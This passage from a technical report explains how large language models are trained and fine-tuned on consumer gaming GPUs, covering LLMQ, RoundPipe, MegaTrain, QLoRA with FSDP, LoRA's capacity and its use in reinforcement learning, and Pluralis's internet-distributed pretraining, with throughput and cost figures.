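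Schultheis and Alistarh also used LLMQ to fine-tune the 7B version of Llama 2 on school mathematics problems, which took about 30 minutes on one RTX 4090. The model's score on GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt, rose from 6 to about 37 percent. Training in BF16 instead of FP8 gave almost the same result, so FP8 did no visible harm in this short run.

### RoundPipe on eight RTX 4090s

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE*, combined offloading with pipeline parallelism. Their program, RoundPipe, addresses uneven loads, a problem that the output layer also caused in the Puro-2B run. They found that existing schedules could leave cards idle for up to 30 percent of the time.

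When the weights are in main memory, any card can run any layer. RoundPipe divides the model into stages of roughly equal duration and assigns them to the cards in turn. With full recomputation, a layer's backward pass takes about three times as long as its forward pass, so a typical forward stage contains three layers and a typical backward stage contains one.

For N cards, M microbatches and S stages, counting forward and backward stages together, the idle share is

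N(N − 1) / (M × S + N(N − 1))

A 32B model with 64 layers has about 21 forward and 64 backward stages. With eight cards and 16 microbatches, the idle share is 56 / (16 × 85 + 56), or 4 percent. An ordinary eight-stage pipeline with the same number of microbatches would be idle 30 percent of the time.

The remaining delay comes from the optimizer, which runs on the CPU and takes almost 10 seconds per step for a 32B model. RoundPipe can start the next step while the update is still running, so every gradient reaches the weights one step late. Luo, Gao and colleagues rely on earlier research that found this harmless. They also tested a version that waits for each update.

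They compared RoundPipe with six existing systems on eight RTX 4090s. For models from 1.7B to 32B, it was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best of them, or 1.15 to 1.63 times when it waited for updates. PyPI's *Large DNNs training framework for consumer GPUs*, RoundPipe's download page, gives the speeds in tokens per second:

| Model | RoundPipe, eight RTX 4090s | FSDP with offloading, eight RTX 4090s | RoundPipe, eight A800s | FSDP, eight A800s |
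|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 65,417 | 35,074 | 84,692 | 85,829 |
| 8B | 24,275 | 4,071 | 28,427 | 29,148 |
| 32B | 5,516 | out of memory | 6,301 | 3,455 |
| 235B, LoRA only | 1,820 | out of memory | 1,796 | out of memory |

On every model, the RTX 4090 server reached at least 76 percent of the speed of the best existing system on the A800s. The paper lists rental prices of $2.32 an hour for the RTX 4090 server and $8.16 for the A800 server. At those prices, training the 32B model with RoundPipe costs about $117 per billion tokens on the RTX 4090s and $360 on the A800s.

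The RTX 4090 speeds are surprisingly high. By the 6ND rule, each card did 132 TFLOP/s of useful work in the 32B test. Recomputing the activations adds about a third, so the cards must have performed about 176 TFLOP/s, above their rated 165. Schultheis and Alistarh measured at most about 103 percent of that rating in a single large matrix multiplication. Luo, Gao and colleagues trained in FP16, so their cards may have summed in 16 bits, which is faster but less accurate. They averaged each speed over ten steps, too few to show whether the lower accuracy would harm learning.

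RoundPipe also needs a lot of main memory, about 20 bytes per parameter. The 32B model took at least 653 GB, and the server had 800 GB available. Training across several servers is only a proposal in the paper.

### The 235B LoRA test

The 235B model in the RoundPipe test is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here about 22 billion. Luo, Gao and colleagues did not train the full model. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the layer uses

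W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. With r = 32, as in this test, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million frozen numbers and only 262,000 trainable ones.

Frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer values. At 16 bits each, the 235 billion weights take 470 GB, close to the 502 GB of main memory that RoundPipe required. The full training state would take about 3,800 GB. QLoRA reduces the memory further by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

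Going from one card to eight made this test only 3.8 times as fast, compared with 7.5 times for the 32B model. This is probably because the cards have to fetch many weights that few tokens in the batch use. The eight A800s were no faster than the gaming cards, which also suggests that transfers limit the speed.

At 1,820 tokens per second, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about an hour and a half. That would be useful for adapting an existing model to a narrow task. But LoRA requires pretrained weights, so the test is no evidence that gaming cards could pretrain a 235B model.

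### MegaTrain on one RTX 3090

MegaTrain, the program by Yuan and colleagues, does the same kind of streaming on a single GPU. The GPU holds two buffers for weights and computes with one while the next layer's weights load into the other. It sends gradients back to main memory, where the CPU updates the weights. The GPU keeps activations from only every few layers and recomputes the rest. In a test on a datacentre GPU, removing the second buffer cut the speed by 31 percent.

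On an RTX 3090, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, MegaTrain trained a 14B model at 341 tokens per second, or 30.2 TFLOP/s. That is 43 percent of the card's usual peak figure of 71 TFLOP/s. Yuan and colleagues list the peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which is the card's speed with 16-bit sums. DeepSpeed's version of full sharding with offloading ran out of memory on the 14B model. It ran the 7B model at 27.5 TFLOP/s, compared with 35.1 for MegaTrain, so on this card MegaTrain improved capacity more than speed.

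Yuan and colleagues count at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 168 GB for a 14B model, but they report using only 104 GB of main memory in the RTX 3090 test. Either the program stored part of the state more compactly or the measurement missed some of it.

The same software trained the 14B model at 122 TFLOP/s on an A100 and 264 on a GH200, which connects an H100-class GPU to main memory by a much faster link. The A100 was four times as fast as the RTX 3090, close to the ratio of their rated speeds. MegaTrain's twelvefold lead over DeepSpeed on the A100 is less informative, because DeepSpeed seems to have been poorly tuned. It trained the 7B model there at only 36 TFLOP/s, hardly faster than on the RTX 3090.

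Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned 7B and 14B models on mathematics problems and got the same accuracy with MegaTrain as with standard methods. This is expected, because streaming the weights changes where they are stored but not the calculation.

The program *SlideDP* (2026) extends layer streaming to several cards. On four RTX 4090s, it sustained a total of 429 to 470 TFLOP/s for models from 1.7B to 32B. That is 65 to 71 percent of the cards' BF16 peak, about the same as LLMQ in BF16. Results from two separate programs now support the claim that offloading need not waste a gaming card's arithmetic speed.

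### Memory capacity and training time

A machine that can hold a model may still take years to pretrain it. The table uses the measured speeds to estimate how long it would take to fine-tune on 10 million tokens and to pretrain on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Machine and software | Model | Tokens per second | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090, LLMQ | 7B | 4,300 | 39 minutes | 377 days |
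| Four RTX 4090s, LLMQ | 7B | 16,500 | 10 minutes | 98 days |
| Four RTX 4090s, LLMQ | 14B | 7,800 | 21 minutes | 415 days |
| Four RTX 4090s, LLMQ | 32B | 3,400 | 49 minutes | 6 years |
| Eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe | 32B | 5,516 | 30 minutes | 3.7 years |
| One RTX 3090, MegaTrain | 14B | 341 | 8 hours | 26 years |

At 7,800 tokens per second, training the 14B model on 280 billion tokens with four cards would take 415 days.

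The problem gets worse for larger models because pretraining time grows faster than memory use. The training state grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N. At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a model twice as large needs twice the memory and four times the computation. Offloading makes the larger model fit but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and recomputation adds to it. Pretraining a 32B model on fewer tokens would save time, but a smaller model trained with the same computation would probably be better.

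LLMQ estimates that four RTX 4090s could pretrain a 1.5B model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. A shorter run on 10 billion tokens took about 40 hours, and renting the cards would have cost less than $50, according to an estimate on the project's PyPI page. The finished model scored about the same as TinyLlama, an earlier small open model, and below Qwen2.5-1.5B.

LLMQ trains a 14B model on four RTX 4090s at about 655 TFLOP/s in total. At that speed, a month is enough to pretrain a model of about 3.8 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Pretraining the 32B model in three months would take about 24 such machines, or 96 cards, even if connecting them didn't slow them down.

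## Fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on two 24 GB cards

Training all the weights of a 70B model requires about 1,120 GB of training state, far more than a desktop computer can hold. In March 2024 Answer.AI, a small research company, released free software that fine-tunes such a model on a desktop with two 24 GB gaming cards (*You can now train a 70b language model at home*, 2024). The software leaves the original 70 billion weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

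### LoRA: training a small correction

RoundPipe's 235B test used LoRA, which adds a trained correction BA to each frozen weight matrix W₀. The full formula also scales the correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that fine-tuning needs to change a matrix in only a few independent directions, which a low-rank product can express. They fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction starts at zero and training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the user can permanently add the correction to W₀, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

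Answer.AI used Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers with an internal width of 8,192. The table gives the number of weights in one layer at rank 64, the rank used in Hugging Face's current guide to the method, *FSDP-QLoRA*.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Frozen weights | Trained numbers at r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 million | 2.1 million |
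| Attention: key and value | 1,024 × 8,192 | 17 million | 1.2 million |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 28,672 × 8,192 | 705 million | 7.1 million |
| Whole layer | – | 856 million | 10.4 million |

The matrices added for fine-tuning, called adapters, have 828 million trained parameters across the model's 80 layers, equal to 1.2 percent of the model's own parameter count. At 16 bytes per parameter, their training state takes about 13 GB.

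LoRA also reduces computation, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows. For an N × N matrix, full training takes N² multiply-and-add operations per token in the forward pass. The backward pass takes another N² to carry the error to the previous layer and N² to calculate the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips that gradient calculation and adds only 6Nr operations for A and B. With N = 8,192 and r = 64, this adds about 2 percent, so LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full training. The 6ND rule, in which N is the number of parameters, becomes roughly 4ND.

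But the frozen weights still take up memory. Hu and colleagues cut the GPU memory for fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, nearly all of which holds the weights. A 70B model's weights take 140 GB in the same 16-bit format, so just holding them would take six 24 GB cards.

### QLoRA: storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the frozen weights to 4 bits each, which allows only 16 possible values. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero. The paper's NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) format therefore places the values close together near zero and further apart towards the extremes, so that each represents about the same number of weights.

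The software divides each weight in a block of 64 by the block's largest absolute value, which puts every weight between −1 and 1, and then rounds to the nearest NF4 value. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, which rounds to 0.246. Multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.0197, an error of about 2 percent.

Each block must also store its own scale, 0.08 in this example. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. **Double quantization** compresses the scales too, storing them as 8-bit numbers in groups of 256, with one 32-bit scale per group. The overhead falls to

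8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

For a 70B model, that saves about 3.3 GB.

Ordinary training cannot improve weights stored this way because an optimizer changes each weight by a tiny amount, and with only 16 values available, nearly every change would round back to the old value. QLoRA therefore uses 4 bits only for storage. It expands each matrix to BF16 just before multiplying with it, and backpropagates through the frozen weights to update the adapters, which stay in 16 bits.

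The third part of QLoRA, a **paged optimizer**, prevents the program from crashing when a long piece of text briefly fills the card's memory. NVIDIA's driver moves the optimizer values to main memory and brings them back for the update. Dettmers and colleagues found that paging caused no slowdown on a 65B model with 16 sequences per batch, but they did not measure cases with heavy paging.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports tests in which rounding a model's weights to 4 bits did little harm. Four LLaMA models of 7B to 65B parameters were fine-tuned on two datasets and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. The average score was 53.1 with NF4 (the paper's 4-bit format), 53.0 with 16-bit LoRA, and 52.2 with an ordinary 4-bit format.

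### Why one 24 GB card is too small

At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take 35 GB, and their compressed scaling factors add about 1 GB. One 24 GB card can't hold that, let alone the adapters and activations. The largest model that Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned on one 24 GB card had 33 billion parameters, and its 4-bit weights took 21 GB. That run lasted less than 12 hours.

The 65B model needed a professional card with 48 GB of memory. Answer.AI points out that even on that card, the weights leave room for only short sequences and very small batches, which makes training slow.

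Two 24 GB cards have 48 GB of memory in total. The simplest way to use both is to put the first 40 layers on one card and the last 40 on the other, but then one card is always idle while the other computes. FSDP instead splits every layer between the cards, so both can compute at the same time on different text.

### One training step on two cards

Answer.AI's software carries out a training step as follows:

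1. Each card takes charge of half of every layer, about 18 GB in 4-bit form over the whole model. With offloading, these halves wait in main memory.
2. Before the first layer, each card loads its own half and receives the other half from its partner. A complete layer takes about 0.44 GB in 4 bits.
3. The card expands the layer's matrices to BF16 as it needs them. The largest takes 0.47 GB in that form.
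4. Each card runs its own sequences through the frozen matrix and the adapters and adds the two results.
5. The card deletes the layer. FSDP has already started copying the next one during the computation.
6. After the last layer, the cards work backwards, gathering each layer again. They carry the error through the frozen weights and calculate gradients for A and B only.
7. The cards combine their adapter gradients, and the optimizer updates the adapters. The 4-bit weights stay exactly as they were.

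Four-bit storage helps here a second time, because the cards gather 35 GB per pass instead of 140 GB.

Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by recomputing activations instead of storing them all. With it, the data saved between layers of a 70B model takes about 2.7 GB per 2,048-token sequence. On a 7B model, Dettmers and colleagues found that checkpointing reduced one large part of the activation memory from 567 MB to 18 MB per sequence, while the adapters took 26 MB. Recomputing requires an extra forward pass, which brings the total arithmetic back up to about 6ND.

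With only two cards, CPU offloading is also necessary in practice. Without it, each card would hold 18 GB of weights and have 6 GB left for everything else. Once the weights are in main memory, the second card probably helps more with speed than with fitting the model. RoundPipe's LoRA test on a 235B model later ran on a single RTX 4090.

### Making FSDP accept 4-bit weights

QLoRA and FSDP both existed by 2023, but they did not work together. The main obstacle was that FSDP could split only floating-point numbers, while quantization programs stored their packed 4-bit weights as integers (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024, *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs*).

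The solution was to label the packed 4-bit weights as BF16 numbers, since four of them fill the same 16 bits as one BF16 number. The values would be meaningless if read as BF16, but FSDP only has to split, send and reassemble them. The QLoRA code then reads the same bits as 4-bit weights. The label has to match the number format of the rest of the model. If the packed weights were labeled as 32-bit and FSDP converted everything to 16-bit, the conversion would scramble them.

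Three more problems came up on the way to a working 70B run:

- FSDP dropped the scales when it split the weights, so the cards could not expand them again. The team attached the scales to the layer instead of to the weights.
- The 4-bit software compressed weights whenever they moved to a GPU. With offloading they move constantly, and compressing them a second time destroyed them. The team added a marker that prevents this.
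- Normal loading would have put a full 16-bit copy of the model in memory for each card, about 280 GB in total. The team loaded and compressed one layer at a time, and kept the weights only once.

Fine-tuning the 70B model takes slightly more than 128 GB of main memory at the start and about 110 GB during training. A desktop with two gaming cards and the usual 32 or 64 GB would not be enough.

### Measured speed and memory

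*Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP* (Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu, 2024) timed the software on two desktops, each with 128 GB of main memory and no NVLink. One had two RTX 3090s, limited to 280 W each, on an older motherboard with slow PCIe connections. The other had two RTX 4090s with full-speed PCIe 4.0. Each test covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens in total. The RTX 3090 machine needed 10 GB of disk space as extra memory to start the 70B model.

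| Model | Two RTX 3090s, tokens per second | Two RTX 4090s, tokens per second | Peak memory per card, GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,240 | 4,500 | 21.0 |
| Yi 34B, offloaded | 434 | 1,018 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, offloaded | 178 | 477 | 14.9 |

In speed tests on dummy text, the 70B run took 3 hours and 17 minutes on the RTX 3090s and 1 hour and 13 minutes on the RTX 4090s.

By the 4ND rule, each RTX 4090 did 67 TFLOP/s of useful work in the 70B test, or 40 percent of its BF16 peak. Counting the recomputed forward pass raises that to about 61 percent. The RTX 3090s reached 35 percent without the recomputation and 53 percent with it. The RTX 4090s ran 2.7 times as fast as the RTX 3090s and have 2.3 times the rated speed, so the cards' arithmetic speed explains most of the difference at this model size, although Whitaker and colleagues attribute most of it to faster PCIe connections.

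Slow connections between the cards mattered more for smaller models with 16-bit weights. On the RTX 3090s, the 7B test took 936 seconds with 4-bit weights. It took 1,199 seconds with 16-bit weights because the cards had to exchange four times as much data.

Sequence length is the other limit. The 70B figures are for sequences of 2,048 tokens, half of Llama 2's maximum. On the RTX 4090s, the smaller Mistral 7B could train on sequences of 24,576 tokens, but its full 32,000 did not fit. Schmid's *Efficiently fine-tune Llama 3 with PyTorch FSDP and Q-Lora* gives settings for training Llama 3 70B on four 24 GB cards with sequences of up to 3,072 tokens. Schmid also avoids Llama 3's special chat tokens because the base model has not learned them, and learning them would require also training the embedding and output layers, which takes more memory.

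Datacentre GPUs were faster, but by less than the difference in their ratings. Four H100s ran the 70B test in 667 seconds at a rental cost of about $3.50, making each H100 3.3 times as fast as an RTX 4090. Two rented RTX 3090s took 18 times as long to do the same work but cost about $2, at the $0.60 an hour that Answer.AI quotes for the pair. Whitaker and colleagues found that total cost ranged only from about $2.40 to $5.20 across all the rented hardware they tried.

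### Later software and smaller cards

Hugging Face soon built the method into its training libraries, where users now choose the number format of the packed weights with a single setting. Its guide still gives 70B as the upper limit for two 24 GB cards. Axolotl, a popular fine-tuning program, also supports the method, and its documentation page *FSDP + QLoRA* describes an option to use disk space when main memory runs out. Benjamin Marie's newsletter *The Kaitchup* reported fine-tuning the newer Llama 3.1 70B on two rented RTX 3090s for $0.66 an hour, so the approach also worked on machines other than Answer.AI's.

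For comparison, Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B using PyTorch FSDP* describes fine-tuning the same model without 4-bit weights, on servers that each had eight 80 GB A100s and 1 TB of main memory.

At the other end of the range, Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, fine-tuned a 1.5B model on an RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card with 8 GB of memory. He timed three configurations on 5,000 short instructions and answers:

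| Optimizer and number format | Sequences per batch | Length limit, tokens | Tokens per second | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, FP16 | 1 | 512 | 500 | 6.2 |
| Paged 8-bit AdamW, FP16 | 2 | 2,048 | 628 | 8.1 |
| Paged 8-bit AdamW, BF16 | 2 | 1,024 | 360 | 7.9 |

At the highest speed, 10 million tokens would take about four and a half hours. Avinash could not measure the card's power, so he assumed it draws 95 W and estimated that it uses 0.15 joules per token.

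His broader conclusions are weaker. He reports that 2,048-token sequences fit in 8 GB, but dividing his token counts by the number of examples gives an average of only 164 tokens, so his data hardly tested that limit. He credits the paged optimizer with a 25 percent speed-up, but that run also used twice the batch size. He advises against BF16 on this kind of card, but the RTX 4090, a card of the same generation, is rated at the same speed for BF16 and FP16, so the BF16 slowdown more likely came from the software.

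All three runs were slow for their hardware. Schultheis and Alistarh trained every weight of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 20,000 tokens per second on an RTX 4090. That is 32 times as fast as the fastest of the three runs, but the RTX 4090 has only five or six times the arithmetic speed of the hardware used in that run.

### Fine-tuning compared with pretraining

In Answer.AI's announcement, "train a 70B model at home" refers to fine-tuning an existing model, not pretraining one from scratch. The phrase is easy to misread because a footnote in the announcement says that "training" may mean either. Willison (2024) clarified the point two days later in a blog note with the same title: "This is about fine-tuning an existing model".

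Fine-tuning a 70B model takes far less computation than pretraining one. A small, specialised dataset typically has around 10 million tokens, whereas Meta pretrained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, 200,000 times as many.

| | QLoRA fine-tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 2 trillion |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 4 | 6 |
| Total FLOP | 2.8×10¹⁸ | 8.4×10²³ |
| Memory for weights and training state | about 50 GB | 1,120 GB |
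| Time on two RTX 4090s | 5.8 hours | 200 years |

Pretraining takes 300,000 times as much computation as this fine-tuning. It processes 200,000 times as many tokens, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from computing the gradients that LoRA skips.

The figures assume a dense model and one pass through the text, and they leave out attention and recomputation. The times use the 133 TFLOP/s that the two RTX 4090s sustained together in the 70B test. Better software would shorten these times, but even at full rated speed the two cards would need 81 years for the pretraining run, if they could hold the training state. Newer models would take longer because they train on more text. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) lists about 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 trillion for Qwen3 8B.

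The 5.8-hour fine-tuning run on a desktop was possible only because Meta had already done the other 99.9997 percent of the computation in a datacentre and published the resulting model. Fine-tuning therefore matters for rules about open models, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone could pretrain a large model on gaming cards.

### How much an adapter can learn

A separate issue is how much QLoRA can add to a good pretrained model, and whether it falls short of full fine-tuning.

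Adapters have limited capacity. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning datasets, at ranks from 1 to 512 and with the best learning rate for each. High-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

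Thinking Machines cites earlier research that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. By this rough calculation, the 828 million adapter parameters for Llama 2 70B could hold about 1.7 billion bits. That is easily enough for ten million tokens, which need at most about 10 million bits. Two trillion tokens would need up to 2 trillion bits, more than 1,000 times the adapters' capacity. The full model can't memorise that much text either, but its 69 billion trainable weights give it more than 80 times the capacity of the adapters.

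Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small datasets depends on where the adapters go and on the batch size. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, but Dettmers and colleagues and Thinking Machines both got clearly better results by adapting the feed-forward matrices too. In one comparison, adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone did better than adapters with the same number of parameters on the attention matrices alone. In some tests, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. Large clusters need large batches to keep their cards busy, so this would be a further obstacle to using LoRA for anything like pretraining.

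mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated some of these experiments on a 4B model, using 6,400 examples for the supervised part, and also found LoRA equal to full fine-tuning when data is scarce.

There is less evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 70B. Dettmers and colleagues say they did not establish this at 33B or 65B because the full fine-tuning runs would have cost too much. Their direct comparisons show no consistent gap up to 3B. At 11B, the largest size in that comparison, 4-bit LoRA scored 60.9 and full fine-tuning scored 62.0.

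LoRA and full fine-tuning can also reach equal scores while changing the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, before and after training. LoRA introduced strong new directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning did not. LoRA forgets less of the original model overall, but these directions cause most of the forgetting that does occur. Weakening them after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and hardly affected its performance on the new task.

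The paper finds that intruder dimensions accumulate when LoRA learns tasks in sequence, and that the damage grows with them. This matters for attempts to get around the capacity limit by training one adapter after another and merging each into the weights. Nobody has published a 70B model built this way on gaming cards.

The scores in the QLoRA paper also show how much depends on pretraining. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on eight datasets and tested their general knowledge with MMLU. The untuned 65B model scored 63.4. Seven of the eight datasets lowered that score, and the best raised it to 63.9. The 7B model gained more, from 35.1 to at most 44.5, but still scored below the untuned 13B model's 46.9.

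Fine-tuning mostly changed behaviour. The same 65B model, trained for 24 hours on about 9,000 conversations, became a chatbot called Guanaco. On 80 test prompts, GPT-4 rated its answers at 99.3 percent of the quality of ChatGPT's answers at the time. Dettmers and colleagues warn that such ratings are unreliable, and they found Guanaco weak at mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning with LoRA

Much of the recent progress of AI models in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. If LoRA works as well as full training for this method, a small group could in principle add reasoning ability to an open model on cheap hardware.

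In theory, LoRA should match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, because the adapter has much less information to store. Every token of the example text carries information in ordinary fine-tuning, but in the common form of reinforcement learning, an answer of thousands of tokens yields one result, right or wrong, which is about 1 bit. Thinking Machines trained an 8B model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which comes to about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, far more than it needs, and it did match full fine-tuning. The company predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers, but it didn't test this.

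Other work supports this. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA "surprisingly competitive" in reinforcement learning and cites an earlier test on a 7B model in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses an extreme version called TinyLoRA, which builds the update from fixed random matrices and learns only how much of each to add. This can reduce the entire update to a single trainable number.

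The newest results are more mixed. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, using the same procedure for every rank:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percent | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Low-rank LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, which scored 77.3 percent in the same test, but training collapsed at rank 128 and above. Larger batches made this worse, and rank 64 then failed too, with both random seeds tried.

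Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but it tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and used a different schedule. Kazakov and Javat conclude that the failure depends on the combination of settings. This is a minor obstacle for someone with two gaming cards, because the ranks that work best also use the least memory. But it supports the warning in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) that researchers understand LoRA less well in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning.

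LoRA did worse on logic puzzles, where Kazakov and Javat got 11.8 percent with rank-8 LoRA and 19.1 percent with full fine-tuning. QuanTA, a different kind of adapter that also trains less than 1 percent of the weights, scored 20.6 percent, so the weakness may be specific to LoRA rather than common to small adapters. But they ran each method only once on these puzzles, and repeated runs of the same method in the mathematics tests differed by several points or more, so the ranking could change with more runs.

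Training a small adapter can still take a lot of computation. If the answers in the Thinking Machines experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, repeating it with a 70B model would take about 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP, counting 2 per parameter to generate each token and 4 to train on it. That is 48 times as much computation as the 10-million-token example. At the speed of the 70B test, two RTX 4090s would need 12 days. The actual run would probably take much longer, because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than training does.

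The base model also sets a limit. On the same hard problems and with the same kinds of adapter, Qwen3 8B reached 84 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, which had similar amounts of pretraining, never scored above 4 percent. Kazakov and Javat suspect that the amount of pretraining explains the gap, though the three models differ in other ways and only Qwen3 also had a full fine-tuning run. A simpler reason may be that in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong, because no answer earns more reward than another. This is true whatever the rank of the adapter.

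## Pretraining over the internet on pooled consumer cards

In all the pretraining described so far, the cards sat in one machine or on one fast local network. In May and June 2026, the AI company Pluralis Research pretrained a language model, Pluralis-8B, on cards that belonged to many people and communicated over the public internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the software, which is also called Agora. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and processed about 500 billion tokens in 40 days, at a steady rate of about 170,000 tokens per second. Outsiders connected 330 single-GPU nodes during the run, but only about 60 at a time.

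The run took 6 × 8.6×10⁹ × 5×10¹¹ = 2.6×10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 1.5 times as much as Puro-2B. Avraham and colleagues report 3.08×10²². Counting attention over the full sequence brings the total to about 3.0×10²², which explains most of the difference.

The obstacle is slow connections. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s, while the InfiniBand links between Puro-2B's servers were 2,000 times as fast. At 200 Mbit/s, the activations for one 4,096-token sequence (84 MB) would take 3.4 seconds to reach the next pipeline stage, while computing on them typically took about 0.3 seconds. An ordinary all-reduce of the gradients would take about 23 minutes, while the whole network computed a step in 49 seconds. Each card also couldn't hold its own copy of the model for training, because the training state takes about 138 GB.

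### How the work moved through the network

Pluralis-8B has 32 layers, which Avraham and colleagues divided into seven pipeline stages. The first stage, or head, had six layers and the input embedding. Five body stages had four layers each, and the last stage, or tail, had six layers and the output layer. Each stage had copies on several nodes, and a contributor's card needed room for only one stage. Pluralis ran the head and tail itself and let contributors join only the body stages.

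About 745 programs called trainers, which need no GPU, routed data between the nodes. A trainer sends one sequence to a node in the head stage, gets the activations back, and passes them to a node in the next stage. After the tail stage calculates the error, the trainer sends the gradients back through the same nodes in reverse order. Each trainer handles one sequence at a time, so it takes hundreds of trainers to keep every stage busy.

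### Compressing the activations between stages

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum. This sum has 5,120 numbers per token in Pluralis-8B, and it is what one stage must send to the next. A method called subspace networks makes the sum compressible by letting every layer write in only about 51 directions out of the 5,120. It builds each layer's output matrices as a product:

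W = Z × Uᵀ

Here U has 5,120 rows and about 51 columns, and all stages share it. Z has only 51 columns, and training adjusts Z instead of the full-size W.

The running sum starts from the token's embedding. One part of the embedding is fixed, so the receiving node can look it up, and the other part stays within the same 51 directions. The sender subtracts the fixed part and multiplies the rest by U, which leaves 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies these by Uᵀ and adds the fixed part back. This recovers the sum exactly, apart from rounding, because every layer's output stays within those directions. The message is a hundred times smaller, which cuts the transfer time at 200 Mbit/s from 3.4 seconds to 0.03. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form.

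The drawback is that the model is more constrained. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model with the same dimensions would have about 12 billion. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) cites earlier company research in which restricted models performed about as well as standard ones at the 8B scale, but there was no unrestricted version of Pluralis-8B to compare it with.

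### Averaging a few weights at a time

Nodes that hold copies of the same stage train on different text, so their weights drift apart unless they exchange gradients or weights. Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients, which change sharply from one step to the next and are useless if they arrive late. Weights change slowly, so a slightly outdated average of them is still useful.

In Agora, each node therefore updates its own weights from its own gradients. Every 20 steps, or about every 16 minutes, the nodes that hold copies of the same stage average 5 percent of their weights. Each round covers a different 5 percent, so averaging all the weights once takes 20 rounds, or 400 steps. A contributor sends about 1.45 Gbit per round, which takes about 7 seconds at 200 Mbit/s.

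The exchange runs in the background while the card keeps training. By the time the average comes back, the node's weights have moved on, and overwriting them would erase that progress. The node instead applies only the correction:

new weights = current weights + (average − weights it sent)

Contributors send their weights to Pluralis's own nodes, which calculate the averages. Avraham and colleagues chose this setup because if a contributor's node dropped out midway through averaging, its part of the model would be left unaveraged for everyone in the stage.

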